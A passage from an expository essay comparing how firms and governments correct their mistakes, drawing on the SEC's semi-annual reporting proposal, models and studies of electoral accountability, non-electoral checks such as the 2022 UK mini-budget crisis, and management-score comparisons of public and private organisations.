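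The SEC's rule was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported criticism from four Wharton professors, Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert. They concluded that the plan overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates its harms. Lambert co-wrote one of the theoretical papers on which the SEC relies. That paper shows that better disclosure generally lowers a company's cost of capital, the return investors demand for holding its shares.

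A rough calculation shows why the two sides can disagree sharply about benefits and harms. At a cost of capital of 8%, saving $198,000 every year is worth about $2.5 million today. For a company worth $1 billion, a rise in the cost of capital to 8.02% would cancel the whole saving, and no study could reliably measure so small a change. For a company worth $50 million, the cost of capital would have to rise to about 8.4% to do the same, so the case for switching is much stronger for small companies.

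### How much correction would be lost

Under half-yearly reporting, shareholders would get first- and third-quarter results three months later than they do now, and second- and fourth-quarter results at the same time as now. The delay would average about six weeks across the four quarters.

The waiting-time formula in the first section implies a far bigger loss, a doubling of the wait, but it assumes that a report has the same chance of ending an error however many months it covers, and a half-yearly report covers twice as much business as a quarterly one. If a mistake lowers profit by a steady amount, and luck varies independently from quarter to quarter, a six-month total is as good a guide to the mistake's effect on profit as two separate quarterly figures. In the software example, half-yearly profit would stay above its old level for three reports and fall below it in the fourth, after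 24 months instead of 21.

Switching from quarterly to half-yearly reports does more harm when a mistake does its damage quickly. A company that suddenly begins to lose $30 million a quarter could lose another $30 million before its shareholders find out. Half-yearly totals can also hide when a problem occurred, since a strong holiday season may offset a poor quarter before it. The SEC accepts that delays in reporting could let bad investments and poor strategies grow into bigger problems before investors react.

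Small companies are the most likely to stop publishing quarterly results. The SEC found that larger companies announced their results in a press release before filing the 10-Q for over 90% of their quarterly reports, but smaller companies did so for only about 56%. The companies with the most to gain from cheaper reporting are therefore often those whose investors have few other sources of information. A company that no longer had to file quarterly reports could also publish its quarterly figures only when they were good, though investors might learn to treat missing figures as a warning.

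Large companies would probably keep publishing quarterly figures, as most British ones did. The law firm article *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) predicts that many companies that switch will still report quarterly, at least at first, and many lenders require quarterly accounts by contract. Doubling the official interval would therefore reduce correction only slightly at these companies, which matter most in the argument about AI advice. But quarterly reports have not made large companies correct their mistakes quickly. General Motors filed them through almost four decades of decline, and Sears filed more than twenty between its last profitable year and its bankruptcy.

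## What elections correct and how well

In most democracies, a government faces a national election only once every two to five years. By the waiting-time formula in the first section, correction can still be fairly quick if each election has a good chance of ending an error. Elections can correct errors in two ways. Fear of losing office may keep politicians from governing badly, or voters may replace a bad politician with a better one. Political scientists call these sanctioning and selection. Both usually depend on retrospective voting, in which people vote for or against incumbents based on how things went under them.

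### Fear of defeat

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, modelled an officeholder who can enrich himself through wasteful public spending, for example by overpaying contractors who pass some of the money back. Voters see what he does and remove him if he takes more than a certain amount. They cannot set the limit at zero, because he would then do better to take all he could at once and leave. Suppose he could take at most M a year, his salary matches what he would earn elsewhere, elections come every T years, and he discounts future income at a rate r. The lowest limit he will respect is then

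M(1 − e^(−rT)).

At a discount rate of 5%, this is 18% of M with four-year terms and about 10% with two-year terms. Shorter terms give voters more control because the punishment comes sooner. A politician in his last term has no election to fear, so he takes all of M.

In Barro's model, voters know exactly what their politician is doing. In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn (1986) assumed that they see only results, which depend on luck as well as effort. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (2023) points out, for instance, that if unemployment soars, voters cannot easily tell mismanagement from outside causes. Voters in Ferejohn's model therefore set a threshold and re-elect the incumbent if results reach it.

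A simple example shows how high voters should set the threshold for re-election. Suppose the result equals effort multiplied by luck, and luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The incumbent knows her luck before she decides how hard to work, and another term is worth 100 units of effort to her. If voters demand a result of 50, she needs effort equal to 50 divided by her luck, which is worthwhile only if her luck is at least 0.5. She delivers 50 half the time and otherwise makes no effort, so voters get 25 on average. If they demand 80, she tries only a fifth of the time and the average falls to 16. If they demand 20, she succeeds four times in five, but the average is again 16. Voters do best with a threshold of 50, even though half of all incumbents then lose office because of bad luck.

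The value of another term also depends on how demanding voters will be later. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found that Ferejohn overlooked this when he concluded that voters should never change their threshold. Voters do better by becoming more lenient over time, because the prospect of a secure job later makes a politician work harder now. If luck is spread evenly, as above, the incumbent's chance of re-election starts at 50% and rises towards 68%. High re-election rates among long-serving politicians are therefore weak evidence that voters have stopped paying attention.

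Ferejohn also showed that voters lose much of their control if each group judges the incumbent by what it gets for itself. An incumbent who needs only a majority can drop any group that asks for too much and favour another, so the groups compete to ask for less. Voters can avoid this by using a shared measure, such as the state of the national economy. Shareholders can agree on one more easily, since they all gain when the share price rises.

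### Choosing better politicians

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), James Fearon argued that voters' threat to punish poor results is fragile when politicians differ in ability or honesty. By election day those results are in the past, and voters want whichever candidate will govern better next term. If they think the challenger would be even slightly worse, they have reason to keep an incumbent with poor results. Past results then matter mainly as evidence of the incumbent's ability and honesty.

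Results in office can be useful evidence of a governor's competence even when they are unreliable. Suppose half of new governors are competent. Competent governors get good results 80% of the time, and incompetent ones 40% of the time. If voters re-elect only governors with good results, two-thirds of second-term governors will be competent.

More recent theory suggests that fear of defeat and selection can each work where the other is weak. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) studied voters who face a mix of conscientious politicians and opportunists. They found that voters can always attain good results in the long run. Where politicians are easy to motivate, fear of defeat can keep opportunists working, though some shirking may persist. Where they are hard to motivate, opportunists will not behave well all the time, and voters rely on selecting conscientious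 politicians.

### Governors who cannot run again

Many American states limit how many terms a governor can serve, which lets researchers study what happens when a governor cannot seek re-election. *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared governors between 1950 and 1986. Under governors who could not run again, taxes and spending per person were higher and state income was lower. The effect on taxes and spending appeared when the governor was a Democrat. In a working-paper version, Besley and Case also found effects on minimum wages and workers' compensation. But when they extended the data to the mid-1990s, the effect on taxes and spending had faded.

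In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011), Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose studied 14 states that had limited governors to one term and later allowed two. Comparing first-term governors under the two rules measures the effect of fear of defeat, because only those under the new rule could run again. Second-term governors under the new rule, like governors under the old one, could not run again, but they had already won re-election. Comparing these two groups measures the combined effect of selection and experience.

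The two effects were about the same size. Spending per person was 4.8% lower under first-term governors who could run again, and 4.1% lower under second-term governors who could not, than under first-term governors who could not. States' borrowing costs were about 0.06 or 0.07 percentage points lower in both cases. Fear of defeat was also associated with economic growth 0.66 percentage points a year faster, about a quarter of the average rate. As more states allowed a second term, more of the governors who could not run again were people voters had already re-elected, which hid the effect of losing the incentive to win another term.

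Lower taxes and spending are a questionable measure of good government, since some voters want more public services. Faster growth and lower borrowing costs are easier to interpret as improvements. In a 2011 study of corruption in Brazil, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan also found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money than mayors who could not.

### Random audits in Brazil

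In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan had already tested whether voters punish corruption when they learn about it. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each town, and the government published a summary of their findings. Ferraz and Finan compared 205 first-term mayors whose audits came out before the October 2004 election with 168 whose audits came out afterwards. Because a lottery set the timing, the two groups were alike in nearly every other way.

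On average, the early audits made no clear difference to whether a mayor won another term, because audits that uncovered corruption and audits that cleared the mayor had opposite effects. About 41% of the mayors audited later were re-elected. An early audit that reported two violations, such as rigged bidding or fake receipts, lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and three violations lowered it by almost 14. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished only mayors who exceeded that level.

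Local radio made the effect stronger. In towns with one AM station, two reported violations cut the chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Radio stations were not placed at random, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in education, urbanisation and political competition.

The audits did the first two steps of correction for voters by finding misconduct and tracing it to the mayor's administration. Even so, a mayor with three publicised violations had more than a one-in-four chance of re-election.

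### When information changes nothing

Later experiments in giving voters information were less encouraging. In the Metaketa project, researchers planned seven randomised trials in six countries to test whether telling voters how their incumbent had performed changed how they voted. The trial in India fell through. Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) pooled the other six and found no overall effect on voting, whether the news about the incumbent was better or worse than voters had expected. They had fixed their method of analysis before seeing the data, so they could not have picked a flattering comparison afterwards.

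In one of the trials, in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo used flyers to tell voters whether the state's audit court had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. In a survey, Brazilians said they would punish an imaginary mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but the flyers about real mayors had no effect on votes.

The results probably differ from those of the audit study because a flyer reaches one household once, while radio news reaches a whole town and a rival can keep repeating it. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger showed the audit's findings on a large screen in the city centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes, according to a newspaper that Ferraz and Finan quote. Outside information seems to work best when a rival politician has a reason to use it.

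### Relief and preparedness

Voters can also reward the wrong policy. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with votes for president in more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on disaster relief, but not where it had spent money on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

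A president who wants votes therefore has reason to neglect disaster preparedness, even though it is a very good investment. Voters may not notice this spending because they don't see the floods it prevents, whereas relief reaches people who have just lost their homes and know who sent the money. Fear of defeat does influence politicians here, but it pushes them towards relief, which is the more expensive policy.

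### Governors, oil prices and sharks

In a 2002 paper, Justin Wolfers tested whether American voters reward governors for luck. Voters in oil-producing states tended to re-elect their governors when the world oil price rose and vote them out when it fell, though governors don't control that price. In states whose economies swing more widely than the nation's, governors also did well in national booms and badly in national recessions.

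Voters do make some allowance for events outside the state. Alt and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that voters judge governors by how their state does relative to the country. Both findings can be true. Suppose one state's economy always swings one and a half times as much as the nation's. When national growth is two points above normal, the state's growth will be three points above normal. Voters who subtract the national boom will still credit the governor with one point of growth he did nothing to produce, and in an equally large recession they will blame him for one point of decline he did nothing to cause.

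Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels made a much stronger claim, that voters blindly punish governments for any misfortune. They saw a sign of this in the 1916 presidential election. That July, sharks killed four people off New Jersey, and holidaymakers deserted the shore. Achen and Bartels estimated that the attacks lowered President Woodrow Wilson's November vote in the beach counties by about three percentage points. The website LegBranch, in *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior?*, quotes their conclusion that election results are "essentially random choices among the available parties".

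The shark result has not held up well. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) collected data on every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found little evidence that attacks reduced the vote for the president's party. The New Jersey effect also became smaller and less certain when they made reasonable changes to the method. A single case chosen for its strangeness was always weak evidence for such a broad claim. Even a real effect would not prove that voters are irrational, because a disaster can show how well a government prepared for it.

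Wolfers's evidence is harder to dismiss, because it covers many elections and concerns something voters plainly care about. It shows that voters sometimes credit or blame governments for things they didn't cause. Boards make a similar mistake when they fire chief executives for an industry slump.

### Wittman and Caplan on voters' errors

In *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989), Donald Wittman argued that elections work as well as markets. He said that theories of political failure usually assume very foolish voters, too little competition or great difficulty in striking political bargains. Economists, he added, would not accept such assumptions about markets so readily. He reasoned that if a party wastes money, its rivals can promise the same benefits for less. Voters need not study every policy, since parties have reputations to protect and opponents have every reason to publicise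 mistakes.

Wittman also argued that many voters' errors cancel out. Suppose 90% of voters are uninformed and choose at random, while 80% of the informed tenth pick the better candidate. The uninformed split evenly and give her 45% of the total vote. The informed add another 8%, so she wins with 53%.

Caplan replies that uninformed voters tend to make the same mistakes. If only 45% of them choose the better candidate in this example, she gets 48.5% of the vote and loses. In a debate statement published at Econlib, he notes that Americans greatly overestimate how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid and welfare, and underestimate how much goes to health and Social Security, the public pension system. People who know more about politics also favour quite different policies from otherwise similar people who know less. He thinks the trouble is that politicians respond closely to public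 opinion and so have to pander to its errors.

Caplan argues that voters make these errors because a mistaken vote does them almost no harm, since one vote hardly ever decides the outcome. A consumer who misjudges a car, by contrast, has to drive it. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin put the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election at about one in 60 million. If the wrong outcome would have cost a voter $10,000, his expected loss from voting wrongly was about a sixtieth of a cent.

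Voters' beliefs about the size of the foreign aid budget can be checked against the record, but Caplan's evidence on trade and immigration is weaker. The gap between voters and economists on those subjects counts as voter error only if the economists are right and want the same things as voters. Wittman can also reply that voters need not understand economics if they judge results, because a party that adopts a popular but harmful policy will preside over worse results and lose votes.

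That reply works when voters can connect the result with the policy. Brazilian voters could make this connection when an audit named the irregularities and a radio station reported them. Voters who credit a governor for the oil price cannot make it. A party may then keep a harmful policy for years because its effects look like bad luck or someone else's fault.

### How often incumbents lose

Members of the US House of Representatives rarely lose re-election. In 2024, about 15 of the nearly 390 who ran again lost, or roughly 4%, including four who lost in their own party's primary. Of the 28 governors who ran again in 2022, only Steve Sisolak of Nevada lost. Presidents lose more often. Since 1945, twelve sitting presidents have stood in a general election, and four lost.

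If only defeat could end a representative's errors, a 4% chance of defeat every two years would imply an average wait of 49 years under the formula in the first section. For presidents, a one-in-three chance every four years would imply ten years. Both figures leave out retirement, term limits and politicians who change course to avoid defeat, as well as the courts, parliaments and bond markets that can act between elections. A few defeats can also matter a great deal. Control of the House changed hands at four elections between 2006 and 2022, although most members who ran kept their seats each time.

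Incumbents are often less secure in other countries. In Brazil's 2004 elections, about 41% of the mayors in Ferraz and Finan's later group who ran again lost. By 2024, the defeat rate among Brazilian mayors who ran again had fallen to about 20%. In India, Yogesh Uppal (2009) found that holding a seat in a state legislature made a candidate less likely to win the next election.

In 2024, the Financial Times found, the governing party lost vote share in every developed country that held a national election, the first time this had happened in almost 120 years of records. Britain's Conservatives lost 251 seats and left office after 14 years. Inflation had risen sharply almost everywhere after the pandemic, so voters were probably punishing many governments for the same shock, including some that had handled it comparatively well.

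A high defeat rate can therefore mean that voters are punishing bad luck, and a low one that incumbents are meeting voters' demands. A defeat can also do damage if the new government drops its predecessor's good policies along with the bad ones.

### The errors voters can see

Voters give most weight to recent events. Healy and Gabriel Lenz (2014) found that Americans mean to judge a president on the whole term but rely heavily on the election-year economy, apparently because those figures are easier to find. People who were given a single figure for growth over the whole term weighed the years more evenly. A government that causes a recession in its first year may therefore escape punishment if growth has returned by its fourth.

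Voters also punish errors more readily when they know whom to blame. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten (1993) studied elections in 19 industrial democracies and found that the economy affected the vote more where one party clearly controlled policy. Under a coalition or a divided legislature, each party can blame the others. Blame is much harder to shift in a town with one mayor and a published audit.

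Most voters pay little attention to less prominent policies, and List and Sturm (2006) note that staying uninformed may be sensible when a policy hardly affects them. But a small group that cares intensely about one issue can still influence a politician. List and Sturm found that environmental spending in American states changed when governors could no longer run for re-election, which suggests that such voters had been affecting it.

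Elections can even encourage policies that harm a minority. Maskin and Tirole show in *The Politician and the Judge* that officials who need votes may pander to public opinion and give too little weight to a minority's welfare. If most voters gain from a new airport, the people under its flight path may be unable to stop it, even if they can plainly see the harm.

Elections are worst at correcting harms that are slow or uncertain. Suppose a government cuts flood defences to pay for a tax cut, and each year there is a 5% chance of a flood that the old defences would have stopped. The chance of such a flood within a four-year term is about 19%, so about four times in five, the government will face voters who have received the tax cut but have not yet been flooded. If the flood comes later, under another party, voters may punish that party instead.

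## How governments are corrected between elections

Elections are rare, but between them a democratic government still faces pressure from its own party, the courts, auditors, journalists, bondholders and people who can move away. A fair comparison with firms should include these pressures, just as it includes the lenders, takeover bidders, activist funds and boards that can stop a badly run firm.

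Even a weak extra check can make a large difference. In the first section's invented example, elections came every four years, each had a 40% chance of ending an error, and the expected wait was 8 years. If the other checks together have a 10% chance of ending the error in any given year, the wait falls to about 4.4 years. This assumes that the other checks don't miss the same errors as voters, but all of them will miss an error that nobody notices.

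### Parliaments, courts, auditors and the press

In a parliamentary system, a government that loses its majority can fall within days to a vote of no confidence. On 24 May 2018 a Spanish court found people linked to the governing People's Party guilty of corruption. On 1 June parliament replaced the prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, eight days after the verdict but more than a decade after many of the offences.

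A party can also remove its own leader, usually when its MPs fear that voters will punish them for the government's results. British prime minister Keir Starmer conceded on 22 June 2026 that he had lost the support of his party's MPs (ABC News, *How Keir Starmer will be replaced as UK prime minister*, 2026). Andy Burnham succeeded him four weeks later, about three years before an election was due.

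Removing a leader sometimes corrects the policy too. Margaret Thatcher's government introduced the poll tax, a flat local charge on each adult, in England in April 1990. Her MPs forced her out that November, and by the following March her successor had announced that the tax would be abolished, though it lasted until 1993. American presidents are much harder to remove, because it takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate, which has never convicted a president.

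Courts act only when someone sues. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but a full case with appeals often takes more than a year. President Trump barred travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries on 27 January 2017, and a judge in Seattle blocked the ban a week later. In June 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a third version. The judges were ruling only on whether the ban was lawful, and this kind of review can't correct the many bad policies that are lawful.

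Audit offices look for waste in programmes they choose to examine, while inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, often start from a complaint. Either may take a year to report, and neither can usually force a change. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, put weapons buying on its list of high-risk programmes in 1990. Downsizing Government's *Trump Administration Efforts to Reform and Cut the Government* quotes the office's complaint in 2014 that the same problems kept recurring. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with about 17 of them in one night in January 2025.

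The press can act as soon as someone leaks a document, but publication may change nothing for years. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, on evidence from faulty accounting software. The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported the victims' doubts about the software in 2009. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in May 2024, four months after a television drama made the case famous.

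### The mini-budget of September 2022

Bond markets can act faster than any of these. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so the yield rises when the price falls. A rise of one percentage point takes roughly 20% off the price of a 20-year British government bond, or gilt, according to Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*

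On 23 September 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng, finance minister to the new prime minister Liz Truss, announced Britain's biggest tax cuts in 50 years, which the government would fund by borrowing. He had skipped the usual independent audit by the Office for Budget Responsibility (Noor Haq, 2022, *Here's a timeline of events leading up to Liz Truss' resignation*).

Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the next few days in a letter to Parliament. On the Friday the pound fell about 4% against the dollar, and long-term gilt yields rose 0.3 percentage points. The 30-year yield rose another 0.5 points on Monday. On Tuesday it fell 0.2 points in the morning and then rose 0.67 points before the evening. Until that week, the largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points.

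Pension schemes made the fall in gilt prices worse. Many had invested in funds that bought gilts with borrowed money. In an example from Pinter and his co-authors, a pension scheme with £100 puts £30 into such a fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the fund's gilts are worth only the £120 it owes. The scheme still has £70 and could rescue the fund, but its trustees may need days to approve the transfer. Meanwhile the fund has to sell gilts, which pushes prices down further.

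By Tuesday evening several of these funds expected to begin winding up the next morning. On Wednesday the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by more than one percentage point that day. The Bank stopped buying on 14 October, as planned, after spending £19.3 billion, according to a second letter from Cunliffe.

Truss had already dropped one tax cut, for the highest earners, on 3 October. She dismissed Kwarteng and dropped a cut in corporation tax on 14 October. His replacement, Jeremy Hunt, withdrew almost all the remaining tax cuts on 17 October. Which?'s *Mini-budget* puts the reversed tax cuts at £32 billion a year. Truss resigned on 20 October, 27 days after the announcement.

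Most of the policy was gone after 24 days, while Coca-Cola took 79 days to bring back its old recipe. Anyone who collected examples the way Boaz did could use these two cases to argue that governments correct mistakes faster than firms.

As with New Coke, every step of the correction was easy. Traders noticed the trouble within minutes, and the cause was clear because the government had announced one package on a known date. MPs could remove Truss quickly because they did not need an election. The package was easy to reverse because most of the tax cuts had not yet taken effect. After Hunt's statement, the British 30-year yield was still 0.6 percentage points higher than on 22 September, but American and German yields had also risen, by 0.35 and 0.42 points.

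The speed was also partly an accident. Pinter and colleagues estimate that forced selling by the pension funds' investment vehicles caused about half of the fall in gilt prices, and the government's plans probably caused the rest. With less borrowed money in the gilt market, the reaction to the same tax cuts might have been slower and milder, and Truss might have kept more of them.

The United States had a similar case in April 2025. Trump announced sweeping tariffs on April 2 and suspended many of them on April 9, after American bond yields jumped.

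Most policy errors never affect bond prices, because bondholders care about repayment, inflation and interest rates. A scheme that wastes £500 million a year costs less than a sixtieth of what Hunt's reversal saved, too little for traders to notice. A bad change to how schools teach reading might not affect the public finances for 15 years. If a government saves money by neglecting prisoners, its bondholders are slightly better off, just as a firm's shareholders can gain from dumping waste.

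### Moving away

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond when an organisation gets worse. People can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Voting is a form of voice, but citizens and firms can also exit by moving. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that households choose among towns much as shoppers choose among goods, so a town that offers poor value loses residents. His model assumed that people know what every town offers and can move without worrying about finding work.

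In practice, people leave a wasteful council's area only when the gain exceeds the cost of moving, much as bidders take over a firm with mediocre managers only when the gain exceeds the takeover premium. If moving would cost a family £20,000 and they expect to stay in their next home for ten years, their council can waste up to £2,000 of their taxes a year before leaving becomes worthwhile.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman began with Nigeria's state railway, whose service stayed poor despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain switched to lorries, and public money covered the railway's losses, so the railway had little reason to improve. Exit can leave a city poorer as well. Detroit's population fell from about 1.85 million in 1950 to 0.7 million in 2010, partly because the car industry declined. Fewer people were left to pay the city's debts and pensions,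 and it went bankrupt in 2013.

### Do government agencies ever die?

Many political scientists once thought that government agencies almost never close. In 1976, Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of the American federal agencies that existed in 1923, about 15%, no longer existed in 1973.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) showed that Kaufman's method favoured durable agencies. It left out any agency founded after 1923 that had closed before 1973, and it covered only agencies inside executive departments. Lewis instead followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251, or 59% (he gives 62%), had ended by 1997. These agencies ended at a rate of just under 4% a year, while the manufacturing plants in the Census data closed at about 2.5% a year.

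However, these endings are weak evidence of correction. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it had lost its name, location and original set of functions, even when its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new transport board took over its remaining duties. Endings also depended on politics, as an agency's risk of ending was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created.

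Agencies can also end under the party that created them. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) covers 63 agencies that President Franklin Roosevelt's government set up between 1933 and 1936. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, and Democratic presidents and Congresses closed most of those that ended. Some were emergency bodies meant to be temporary.

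British government agencies have faced a real risk of closure, but the evidence suggests that this did little to remove the bad ones. James, Petrovsky and colleagues, in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied the executive agencies that carried out much of the government's work between 1989 and 2012. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially if the agencies got a lot of press attention, and the replacements performed no better.

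Carpenter and Lewis (2004) point out in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that closing an agency is costly and hard to undo, so politicians may sensibly wait until they know more about how it performs.

### Policies that outlast their reasons

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, model how people who adapt to a policy come to have more to lose if it ends, and so more reason to defend it. Suppose a tariff lets a farmer earn £50,000 a year from sugar, when she could earn £40,000 from wheat. At first the tariff is worth £10,000 a year to her. She then sells her wheat machinery and buys sugar equipment, so without the tariff she would earn only £20,000. The tariff is now worth £30,000 a year to her. If it costs consumers £20,000 a year per farmer, they could have outspent the farmers on lobbying at the start, but no longer can.

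Coate and Morris show that this process can leave everyone worse off than they would have been under a different sequence of policies. It can also protect good policies. If a foreign lender insists on a reform for a few years, firms may adapt to the reform and defend it after the lender has gone.

*How long do policy changes matter?* examines more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly passed or rejected in referendums from 1900 onwards. The two groups of policies started with almost the same support, so later differences between them are probably due to the vote itself. Passing made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later.

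If states reliably corrected their mistakes, they would have repealed most of the bad policies that narrowly passed and adopted most of the good ones that narrowly failed. The gap between how often narrowly passed and narrowly failed policies are in effect should then have shrunk over the decades. Some of that gap may be harmless, though, because keeping a policy can be better than repealing it once people have adapted to it.

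### What officials do with evidence

Officials may keep bad policies because nobody shows them better ones. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies, and they changed their beliefs after learning the results. They valued studies with larger samples more.

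In the other experiment, the researchers invited mayors to a session about tax reminder letters, a cheap policy that had worked elsewhere. Learning about the research made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. Columbia Business School describes this effect, measured 15 to 24 months later, as a 33% increase, which implies a rise from about 30% to 40% of municipalities.

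American cities did little better with evidence from their own trials. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 cities. Each trial had tested a nudge, a small change in how a city communicates with people, such as a reworded letter. The cities adopted the new version after only 27% of the trials, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that cities adopted the new version 25% of the time even when its measured effect was negative.

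The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent. Staff could keep sending an improved letter as part of their normal work, but a new one needed someone to take charge of it. These cities had already found a problem and identified its cause, but they often failed to fix it.

### Governments without these checks

Most of the checks that correct governments between elections are weak or absent in autocracies, where rulers can censor newspapers, dismiss judges and jail rivals. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain from hungry villages based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and continued it. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. The economist Amartya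 Sen argued that a major famine has never occurred in a working democracy with a free press.

An autocracy can still change course quickly once its rulers want to, since no court or opposition can delay them. China kept strict Covid controls for nearly three years, then dropped most of them in December 2022, within two weeks of protests in its major cities.

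## Public and private organisations compared on the same measures

Plant closures and election defeats are too different for their frequencies to show much about whether markets or elections correct mistakes faster. Economists have come closer to a direct test by using the management survey, which scores day-to-day practices from 1 to 5, on both public and private organisations. If outside correction works faster on private organisations, a smaller share of them should be badly run at any one time.

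That inference has a gap, because a sector with few badly run organisations may correct them quickly or may produce fewer of them. Suppose a fraction a of the sound organisations becomes badly run each year, and a fraction c of the badly run ones recovers or is replaced by sound ones. In the long run, a/(a + c) of all organisations will be badly run. With a at 5% and c at 10%, that is a third. Doubling c to 20% lowers it to a fifth, but so does halving a to 2.5%.

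### Management scores by type of owner

*Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) drew on about 10,000 interviews in 20 countries. Government-owned factories, hospitals and schools all scored lower on management practices than private ones, even after adjustment for country and size. The average gap was 0.14 points, about the same as the gap between American and Swedish manufacturers. It came mainly from differences in how they managed staff. Public bodies more often promoted people for long service and kept persistently poor performers in their jobs.

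The gap of 0.14 is small compared with the differences within each sector. It is about a fifth of the standard deviation of manufacturers' scores, which is 0.664. If scores in both sectors follow bell curves with that standard deviation, a randomly chosen public organisation will outscore a randomly chosen private one 44% of the time.

Private firms also differ greatly by type of owner. Among manufacturers and retailers of similar size, industry and country, companies with widely scattered shareholders scored highest, followed by those owned by private equity funds, which buy whole companies to resell them. Family firms with an outside chief executive did nearly as well. Government-owned firms ranked below all of these, but above family firms run by a family member and firms still run by their founders, which came last. Multinationals averaged 3.25, against 2.62 for firms that did not export.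 That difference is more than four times the public-private gap, though it is not adjusted for size or country.

Handing a firm to a relative can do more damage than state ownership appears to. Scur and colleagues cite a study by Renata Lemos and Daniela Scur in which firms that chose a family member as the next chief executive later scored almost one standard deviation lower than those that chose a professional manager.

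Public bodies may also be worse at the first step of correction, recognising their own weaknesses. At the end of each interview, the interviewer asks managers to rate their own organisation's practices from 1 to 10. Most rate them too highly, and Scur and colleagues report that this is especially marked in the public sector.

### Schools, hospitals and a civil service

Whether public or private schools are better managed depends on the type of public school. In *Does Management Matter in Schools?* (2015), Nicholas Bloom, Renata Lemos, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared more than 1,800 schools in eight countries. Government-funded schools with a good deal of independence, such as English academies and American charter schools, scored higher for management than both ordinary state schools and private schools.

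Bryson and Green, in *Do Private Schools Manage Better?*, used a different survey of British workplaces and found that state schools made more use of modern personnel practices than private schools did. Those practices were associated with better performance in state schools but not in private ones. A private school may keep its pupils for reasons largely unrelated to how it appraises its teachers, such as its reputation or who else attends.

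Management scores are worth comparing across sectors only if they measure something useful in both. They seem to do so in hospitals. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2014) report in *The New Empirical Economics of Management* that British hospitals scoring one standard deviation higher had death rates after heart attacks about one percentage point lower, for example 16% instead of 17%. Schools with higher scores also have better test results.

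Nigeria's civil service is an exception. Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger followed 4,721 public projects there, including dams, roads and boreholes. They found that organisations with higher management scores were less likely to complete their projects, and that organisations that gave officials more freedom completed more. Rasul and Rogger thought that close monitoring had discouraged officials who already wanted to do the job well. If so, an organisation with a low management score does not always need correcting.

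Even where the scores work well, they cover only daily operations, not strategy or policy. A hospital can score 5 for how it moves patients between wards even if the health ministry should never have built it. The survey can show that a government runs its hospitals about as well as a private owner would, but not how quickly governments abandon bad wars or taxes, or firms abandon bad mergers.

### What happens when governments sell firms

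Privatisation changes a firm's owner but not its products or, at first, most of its staff. In *From State to Market* (2001), William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed the evidence and concluded that private firms are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Many of the studies they covered compared a firm's results in the three years before and after its sale. Profit and output per worker usually rose after the sale.

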